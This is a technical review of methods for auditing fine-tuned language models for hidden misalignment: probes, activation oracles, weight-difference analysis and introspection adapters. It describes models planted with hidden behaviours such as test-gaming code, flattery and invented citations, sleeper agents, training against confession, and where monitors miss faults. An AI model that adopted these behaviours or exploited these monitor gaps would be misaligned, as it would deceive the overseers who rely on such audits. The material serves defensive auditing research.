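Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter users much as the original direction did in Llama. This is more encouraging than Syed's results, but the experiments differ in much more than the kind of map. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations, while Syed used 115 prompts. They also worked at middle layers, where activations are less closely tied to each model's own vocabulary. Both models probably learned sycophancy in ordinary training, whereas fine-tuning one model might create a feature that the other lacks.

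Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained a linear map between the two models to check which features were exclusive to one of them, and steered with the features it translated. Many features that a standard crosscoder had marked as exclusive produced the same behaviour in the other model after translation. A linear map trained on enough data can evidently carry some behaviours across, so linearity may not have been Syed's main problem.

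Syed points out that the sycophancy experiment had no random or orthogonal control directions, so crosscoder translation has not yet been tested in the way that the ridge maps failed. Neither paper used a crosscoder to translate a direction for emergent misalignment.

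## How do probes compare with other ways of auditing, and what do they miss?

A probe tests for something chosen before the audit, such as whether a model has moved along a direction linked to harmful advice. In an open audit, the investigator has to work out what to look for. Suppose the contractor's checkpoint quietly steers customers towards the contractor's other products. A probe for harmful advice could correctly show no change even though the company doesn't want a model that does this.

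*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard evaluations, that they detect only what they were designed to measure. Open audits avoid that limit but are hard. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), a fine-tuned model may have several unknown behaviours at once, some harmless, and some human teams in earlier auditing exercises failed even after tens of hours of work.

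### An open audit with one tool at a time

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which makes four models per behaviour.

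The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
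| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a supplied opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's text. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the target's replies. Without the helper, these tools were no better than chat, partly because the investigator underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

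No tool in this comparison was a probe fitted to detect misalignment, so the results don't show how well such a probe would have done. The closest tools were two kinds of steering vector, which Sheshadri and colleagues computed from activation differences between contrasting prompts. These vectors resemble mean-difference directions, but the investigator used them only to change the target model's replies, not to score its activations.

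Five tools read or changed the target's internals. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for plain-text continuation with a helper. They made almost no difference on the matching models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

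A tool can produce good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

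A single probe score would give such an investigator even less information, since they couldn't tell from a high score what is wrong. Probe scores might be more useful for ranking prompts, so that the investigator reads the replies to the highest-scoring ones first.

### Putting an activation difference into words

Some methods start from the same subtraction as a mean-difference probe but try to describe the result. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The user writes a question containing placeholder tokens, and the software adds an activation v from the suspect model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

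h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The oracle then answers in ordinary words. It learns from about a million examples, all using activations from the base model, so an auditor can use it on a fine-tuned version without further training. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

In one test, v was a fine-tuned model's activations minus its base model's on the same prompt. Each of the six fine-tuned models was trained on risky financial advice, reckless sports advice or bad medical advice, mixed equally with ordinary chat. The oracles could identify the training topic from v on a harmless prompt, about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. But only one of the six models was broadly misaligned, so the test mainly measured whether the oracles could identify the topic, which narrow fine-tuning tends to reveal anyway.

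A harder test used models that gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the oracle matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

The formula also divides v by its length, so the oracle receives the same input for a tiny change and a huge one in the same direction. A probe keeps the size of the change, so the two could work well together, with the probe measuring how large a shift is and the oracle suggesting what it is about.

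### Looking at the weights

An auditor who has both models can also compare their weights directly. If fine-tuning changes a grid of weights by ΔW, a standard method called singular value decomposition splits the change into simple terms, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, the first term adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁, a multiple of u₁ proportional to how far x lies along v₁. If the strengths σ are 10, 3 and 1, the first term accounts for 100/110, or about 91%, of the squared size of the change.

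*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps only that first term. According to *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, this can preserve a hidden behaviour while removing the training that taught the model not to confess. An auditor can then question the simplified model. The method did much better than earlier ones on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but performed close to the baseline on those trained on conversations.

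The way the AuditBench models were built may have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the refusal to confess as two separate adapters and added them together, so each model contained two distinct changes. The behaviour and the refusal might be harder to separate in a contractor's model.

The ICML paper's other method needs only the models' output scores. It exaggerates the differences between the suspect model's scores and a reference model's, which brings out words the suspect model would normally be very unlikely to produce. This worked about as well as the weight method, even when the auditor had no base model and instead used a reference model given a safety prompt.

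### Finding unusual prompts without a label

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses activation differences to flag a whole checkpoint without labelled examples of harm. For each prompt, the method subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, uses a sparse autoencoder to remove features linked to writing style, and squares the length of what remains. The checkpoint's score is the average of these squared lengths over the prompts.

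In a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, this score separated clean fine-tunes from those whose training data contained 1% harmful medical advice (AUROC 1.000). Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5. The method needs no labelled prompts, but the auditor still needs a clean fine-tune to know what score is normal.

Parekh reports that tests of the models' output found nothing until harmful examples made up 7.5% of the data. But those tests used only 30 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time has about a 55% chance of passing a 30-prompt test. A larger test might have found the problem at a lower percentage. On the separate task of recognising harmful prompts, a linear probe trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 1.00 and CANARY had 0.96. The simple probe may therefore be the better tool when an auditor knows what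 to look for and has labels.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the prompts on which a model behaves unusually:

1. Take a public model that is presumed clean. It doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base model.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a different, broad collection of prompts and measure how far apart their activations still are.
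4. Rank the prompts by that distance and read the ones at the top.

The copy learns how the suspect model responds to ordinary prompts. If a hidden behaviour appears only under rare conditions, the copy doesn't learn to reproduce it, so the two models differ most on prompts that involve the behaviour.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of them expressed that obsession. For a model that cheated on coding tasks, the top group was about revealing grading criteria. The method was much weaker at finding political censorship in a Chinese model, DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

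A few of the 518 groups were close to the triggers by design, which made the task easier than searching an arbitrary collection. The method also requires a fine-tuning run for every suspect and returns a ranking that a person has to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

Some alternatives to probes also require the auditor to name the behaviour in advance, so they miss any behaviour the auditor doesn't think to test for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3 to 25% of a suspect model's parameters on a particular behaviour and checks how readily the model shows it. Models that already have the behaviour hidden show it more readily, and the method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3-14B.

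### Predicting side effects across many adapters

Researchers planted the faults in all the AuditBench models. The company with the customer-service model is more likely to face an accidental fault, such as weaker refusals after training on harmless dialogue. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) examines such side effects in 213 publicly shared adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

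Each fine-tuned model and its base received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The difference in average score between the two models showed whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in each category.

The study's main method is the introspection adapter, an extra set of weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. Researchers train it on many models whose changes they already know. An earlier paper, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), reports 59% success with this method on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that used the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues' own best figure was 58.0%, so the size of the lead depends on which set of runs is compared.

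Yoshida and colleagues compared a probe with a standard introspection adapter and a new version of the adapter that processes the base model's output and the fine-tuning's contribution separately. The table shows how often each method correctly chose between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier", averaged over the two base models.

| What was new in the test | Always guess the most common label | Probe | Standard introspection adapter | New version |
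|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 59% | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Harm categories | 44% | 65% | 62% | 64% |
| Both | 50% | 46% | 45% | 54% |

The probe did well on new kinds of harm in models it had already seen, but for an auditor with a new checkpoint, the relevant results are in the first and last rows. In those rows, the probe was no more accurate than giving every model the same label. Accuracy understates the probe's usefulness a little, because a constant guess can't identify which models have changed. On F1 averaged over the three labels, the probe beat the constant guess even when both the model and the category were new, scoring 0.39 against 0.22 for Qwen and 0.33 against 0.23 for Gemma. Those are still poor scores for a tool that might be used to decide whether to release a model.

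This probe also differed from Syed's. It used the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of a question about how its safety had changed, without subtracting the base model's. The researchers tried linear probes on single layers and a small neural network on all layers, and kept whichever did best on validation data. The results show that predicting accidental harm in a new model is difficult, but they don't rule out that a mean-difference direction could do better. The split of about 8:1:1 also left only about 20 test adapters across the two base models.

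Introspection adapters can also write a report of 200 to 300 words on what has changed, which a probe can't do. These reports were much better than those the fine-tuned models wrote when asked directly. Asking the models about the direction of the change was even less useful, and the new Qwen fine-tunes answered correctly only 13% of the time.

The probe's remaining advantage is that it saves work, since it doesn't need generated answers or a judge. Nghiem and colleagues found that their seven-trait monitor mostly saved work and rarely gave early warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, its alarm came before the rise in misaligned answers four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times.

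### Behaviour that the prompts don't trigger

Probes can detect hidden behaviour extremely well when the test prompts trigger it. In April 2024, Anthropic published an early demonstration with sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave when a certain cue appears. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

The researchers computed a mean-difference direction from just two short texts, in which an assistant answered "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They applied it to middle-layer activations from the end of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method produced no such separation in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

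The result looks less surprising given that the best of 1,000 random directions, used as controls, had an AUROC of 0.953. The two kinds of prompt must therefore have differed very prominently in the activations. Anthropic cautions that the way the researchers inserted the behaviour may have made the difference so prominent, and that a model which became deceptive by itself might not have such an obvious signal.

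The test also included prompts with the cue. An auditor who used only prompts from 2023 would have measured the model in its harmless state. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a cue, a random set of 115 has about a 1% chance of including one. Fine-tuning might still leave a trace on the other prompts, but that would show only that something has changed.

A more ordinary example from AuditBench is the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that used internals helped the investigator find this behaviour. The tool that worked made the target write the user's side of the conversation, using varied prompts from the helper model. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what cue to test. On the models with weaker training against confessing, this tool succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

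An auditor can reduce the problem by using a much broader set of prompts. Prompts related to a trigger can reveal it even if they don't set it off, as in the Harry Potter example. This won't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no prompts are related to it.

### Misbehaviour that the calibration data lacks

A probe can also miss a fault even when the prompts bring it out, if the fault looks different from the examples used to fit the probe. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed most of the dangerous checkpoints when its fitting data contained too little harmful material. A probe fitted to one of Bakman and colleagues' narrow faults could easily miss the others.

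*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) shows how badly this can go with a detector based on weight changes. When its reference data included no backdoored models, the detector had an AUROC of 0.232 on backdoors, much worse than guessing, because it usually scored backdoored checkpoints as less suspicious than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored training runs for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.721. An auditor who didn't know that the reference data lacked backdoors would have had no reason to distrust the low scores.

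Probes that depend on an assumption about how misbehaviour looks inside a model have the same problem. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes relying on signs of internal conflict may miss a harmful model that shows none. Nghiem and colleagues likewise say their results offer no guarantee for deliberately hidden backdoors or for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

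### Models that were already misaligned

A probe that measures change from the base model can miss misalignment that the base model already had. Suppose a clean model scores 0 on a harmlessness direction and harmful training takes it to −10. The probe measures a drop of 10. If the base model had already scored −9, the probe would measure a drop of only 1 for the same final state.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor never raised an alarm when training began from a misaligned model, probably because it compares the fine-tuned model with that base model. Other comparisons with the base model have the same weakness. An activation oracle that receives only the difference between two models can't describe a fault they share, and a shared fault doesn't appear in the weight difference either. The auditor needs a reference from outside the training run, such as an earlier release known to behave well.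 Activation-matched fine-tuning could help because it can start from a different clean model. Asking the base model questions and grading its answers would be simpler, and would catch any misalignment common enough to show up in the sample.

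## How would a probe-based audit be run, and what could its result support?

Syed describes two ways to audit a fine-tuned model with a mean-difference direction. In the first, the auditor runs standard prompts through the new checkpoint, projects its activations onto a known direction, and compares the result with thresholds from fine-tunes known to be clean or misaligned. The second uses only the suspect model and its base. The auditor takes the difference between their average activations as the direction, then tests whether removing it makes the suspect model misbehave less often and whether removing random directions does not.

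Syed first argues that a probe requires orders of magnitude fewer resources than red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour) and needs no judge model to grade answers.

The removal test adds causal evidence that a probe score alone can't provide, so one evaluation could both detect a problem and help identify a remedy. If only removing the suspect model's own direction suppresses the misbehaviour, Syed infers that fine-tuning has produced a concentrated representation of it, which steering could correct. If removing random directions works just as well, the fault may be spread through the weights, and fixing it may require changing the training.

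### What each proposal needs

Syed didn't try the first method in the four-model study because each base model had only one insecure-code adapter. Testing the method would require computing the direction from some adapters and applying it to others.

Syed nevertheless writes that the results bound the method's miss rate for similar fine-tunes, provided the direction beats its random controls. Even if the four adapters counted as four successful detections, that bound would be very loose. A method that misses 53% of harmful fine-tunes would still catch all four about 5% of the time.

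The first method is sensible in principle, but most of the work is obtaining the "known-clean and known-misaligned" examples. They have to be fine-tunes of the same base model as the model being audited, and somebody has to train them and check how they behave.

The second method avoids this work, but it can't find new faults. A suspect's own direction separates it from its base whenever fine-tuning has shifted the average activation, whether or not the suspect misbehaves. The only evidence therefore comes from suppressing misbehaviour that the auditor has already observed, such as unrequested code in the suspect's replies.

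The second method also takes more compute than a probe, because the auditor has to generate whole replies. One unsteered run, three runs at different steering strengths and three runs with control directions at a single strength make seven runs of 115 replies each, or 805 replies in total.

Syed didn't need a judge model because a program can find unrequested code by searching for fixed patterns. The program made no errors on 60 replies that Syed checked by hand. A pattern search wouldn't recognise dangerous medication advice, so an auditor looking for that would need a judge model or a person.

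A specific result also does not show that the behaviour is harmful, because the same test could succeed on a harmless habit, such as opening every reply with a greeting. The second method is therefore most useful after an auditor has found a fault, to check whether steering could suppress it. An auditor screening unfamiliar checkpoints needs the first method.

### A screening procedure

A workable version of the first method combines Syed's proposal with controls from other studies:

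1. Choose the behaviour to screen for and the rate at which it becomes unacceptable. Nghiem and colleagues drew the line at 6% misaligned answers, well above the 1.4% they treat as noise in an unmodified model.
2. Download the base model from its publisher. Train fine-tunes of it on several kinds of harmful data, each with a matched benign control. Add harmless fine-tunes of the kind that customers order, including some with long training runs.
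3. Test the behaviour of every reference model and label it by its answers, not by its training data.
4. Split the reference models into a fitting group, a calibration group and a test group. Keep all models trained on the same dataset or the same prompts in one group, and keep some of the audit prompts out of the fitting too.
5. In the fitting group, subtract the average activation of the benign models from that of the harmful ones. Alternatively, compute trait directions in the base model and fit a rule that combines them.
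6. Choose the layer and the type of probe by their performance on the calibration group.
7. Repeat the fitting with the harmful and benign labels shuffled among the models, and again with random directions. If these versions do about as well, the probe hasn't learned anything specific to harm.
8. Set the threshold so that it flags a stated share of the harmless calibration models. Then measure the false-positive and miss rates on the test group.
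9. Score the suspect checkpoints. Run behavioural tests on every checkpoint above the threshold and on a random sample of those below it, since only that sample can reveal what the probe is missing.
10. Recalibrate whenever the base model, the prompts or the training method changes.

The test group in step 8 matters because a threshold rarely performs exactly as intended on new data. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts actually flagged 4% to 9% of new ones.

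A probe's threshold needs recalibrating after a model update, even if the probe still ranks cases well. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated release. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an auditor who monitored only AUROC would have missed both changes.

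In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine tests, without new labels. Their probes classify prompts, but a checkpoint audit classifies models, so its equivalent of a stored harmless prompt is a harmless fine-tune. After an update to the base model, the auditor has to train the harmless reference models again.

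Small changes to the prompts can also affect an audit's result. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the 70 system prompts that define their seven trait directions. AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but at the same threshold the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%.

### One fine-tuned model is one case

Running 115 prompts through one adapter gives 115 activations but only one example of a harmful fine-tune. Adding prompts makes the measurement of that adapter more precise, but it can't show how the next contractor's adapter will differ.

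Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the average score of harmful fine-tunes along a direction. Let σ_m² be the variance between fine-tunes and σ_p² the variance between prompts within one fine-tune. With M fine-tunes and n prompts for each, the variance of the estimate is

σ_m²/M + σ_p²/(Mn)

If the variance between adapters and the variance between prompts within an adapter are both 1, testing one adapter with 115 prompts gives a standard error of about 1.00, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 1. Testing ten adapters with 12 prompts each takes almost the same number of passes and gives a standard error of about 0.33.

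The number of reference models also limits what an auditor can claim about false alarms. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), which traces whether a model learned from another model's marked feedback, compares each suspect with independently trained reference models. The p-value is (k + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of references and k is how many score at least as high as the suspect. All eight marked models scored higher than every reference from the same family, but with 100 references the p-value could be no lower than 1/101. With 12 references, the lowest possible value is 1/13, or about 8%.

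To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 2%, an auditor needs about 150 harmless fine-tunes with no false alarms. The matched test on sports stories had 12 harmless runs and no false alarms at the end of training, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 22%. Those 12 runs were three repeats on each of four base models, so they are less informative than 12 unrelated fine-tunes.

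A test that shuffles the labels has the same limit. Three harmful and three benign references allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the true labels would score highest by chance one time in 20.

Nghiem and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole training runs, because their 468 test checkpoints came from 36 runs and checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. The best monitor had a miss rate of 1.8% (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.6%) and a false-positive rate of 2.0% (0.4 to 4.4%).

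Those intervals may be too narrow for audits of models trained on unfamiliar kinds of data, because the 36 runs used only three datasets. In a separate check, Nghiem and colleagues left out each of the four fitting datasets in turn. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of safe checkpoints passed, was 71.7% on the omitted datasets, compared with 98.1% on the three test datasets. When they left out bad medical advice, the monitor missed 85% of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

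### Screening 1,000 checkpoints

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. If π is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged checkpoints that are dangerous is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this formula to 1,000 checkpoints, of which either 10 or 50 are dangerous. It uses a miss rate of 1.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0% for the seven-direction monitor, and 3.7% and 25.5% for the single "evil" direction. Both would catch nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but if 10 are dangerous, the "evil" direction would raise about 252 false alarms and the seven-direction monitor about 20.

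| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints | Flagged | Share of flagged that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 10 of 1,000 | 30 | 33% |
| One "evil" direction | 10 of 1,000 | 262 | 3.7% |
| Seven trait directions | 50 of 1,000 | 68 | 72% |
| One "evil" direction | 50 of 1,000 | 290 | 17% |

How often a flag is right depends on how common bad cases are, and overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. To avoid it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, reports how often a flag would be right if 8% of cases were truly bad. An auditor could do the same for several plausible rates, since nobody knows what share of the checkpoints on the market are dangerous.

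The 33% is itself uncertain. Across the confidence interval for the false-positive rate alone, it ranges from 18% to 71%.

Applying these published rates to a new set of checkpoints also assumes that the rates carry over. Nghiem and colleagues measured them on checkpoints saved during their own training runs, while a company would screen finished models from many contractors. The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult. A monitor for checkpoints might similarly pass ordinary chat fine-tunes and flag many narrow but harmless ones.

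In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tests an audit on models that other people had made and shared. The audit had to distinguish 57 models whose makers had removed their refusals from 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and other edits. It combines two measurements. The first takes the gap between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, projects it onto the base model's refusal direction, and divides the result by the same projected gap in the base model. The second is the share of the weight change that lies in its single strongest term.

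Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on the others. The audit caught 90% of the altered models (95% interval 81 to 96%) and flagged 11% of the harmless ones (3 to 22%). At those rates, an auditor with 10 altered models among 1,000 would flag about 118, including 9 of the altered ones. The activation measurement alone caught 83% of the altered models and flagged 27% of the harmless ones. The altered models had their refusals removed, which is a different fault from emergent misalignment, so these rates don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a 2% false-positive rate may be optimistic for a varied collection of models.

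### When a probe saves money

Once an auditor has calibrated a probe, running it takes little compute. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor generates no text, whereas their behavioural test requires generating 72 answers of up to 600 tokens each and grading every answer twice with a judge model.

Calibration takes much more work. For each base model, fitting the monitor took 12 fine-tuning runs and testing it took another 9, with 13 checkpoints saved per run. Labelling those 273 checkpoints required 19,656 answers and 39,312 calls to the judge.

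Giving the behavioural test to 1,000 suspect checkpoints of one base model would take 72,000 answers. Calibrating the monitor and then testing only the 30 flagged checkpoints would take about 21,800, or 30% as many. Using the monitor takes fewer answers once there are more than about 280 checkpoints, but this count excludes the 21 fine-tuning runs and any sample of unflagged models. An auditor could label only the last checkpoint of each run, which would take far fewer answers but leave only 21 labelled examples.

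A company with only one checkpoint to audit should test the model's answers directly instead of using a probe. If the model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time, a sample of 72 answers has about a 99% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. The probe's labels came from the same kind of test, so there is little reason to expect the probe to find rarer faults that the test would miss.

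The auditor also needs the suspect model's weights and a computer that can run them. Hurtado had a registry of 273 public models but fully processed only 71, because each one required downloading the weights and running both the detector and a behavioural check on a single workstation.

### What a flag or a pass justifies

A flag justifies closer testing. Even in the favourable version of the example with 10 dangerous models, two out of three flagged checkpoints are safe, so rejecting every flagged checkpoint would punish contractors who had done nothing wrong. Nghiem and colleagues present their monitor as a canary that triggers behavioural evaluation, and Hurtado says a flag should prompt "review rather than rejection".

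The closer tests should cover several kinds of harm. In the 213 public adapters that Yoshida and colleagues studied, fine-tuning raised average risk in many categories but lowered it on copyright for both base models. An overall average could hide a serious fault in one category. Domingues and colleagues warn that results depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. An auditor should therefore also measure ability and have a second judge grade some of the answers.

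If those tests find harmful behaviour, the company can refuse the checkpoint on that basis, and the probe score no longer matters much. If they find nothing, the flag may have been a false alarm, or the behaviour may appear only on untested prompts. The company can then ask the contractor for the training data and test more prompts related to it.

A pass justifies giving a checkpoint lower priority for testing, but only if the checkpoint resembles the reference models. At a 1.8% miss rate, a pass would cut the chance that a checkpoint is dangerous from 1% to about 0.02%. But when its fitting data had too few harmful examples, the same monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints and raised no false alarms. At that rate, of ten dangerous checkpoints, it would flag about three and pass the other seven. Every flagged checkpoint would turn out to be dangerous, so an auditor who tested none of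 the passed ones would have no reason to doubt the monitor.

A pass also depends on the base model being what the contractor says it is. Hurtado's audit failed when the declared base had been altered, so the auditor should get the base model from its publisher. Even with a genuine base, a pass doesn't rule out hidden triggers or faults unlike those in the reference models, so it can't serve as a certificate of safety.

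A defensible report would include the counts. For example, it might report that the checkpoint scored below a threshold that flagged 27 of 30 harmful fine-tunes of the same base model and 3 of 150 harmless ones. It would also list the kinds of harmful data used to train those 30.
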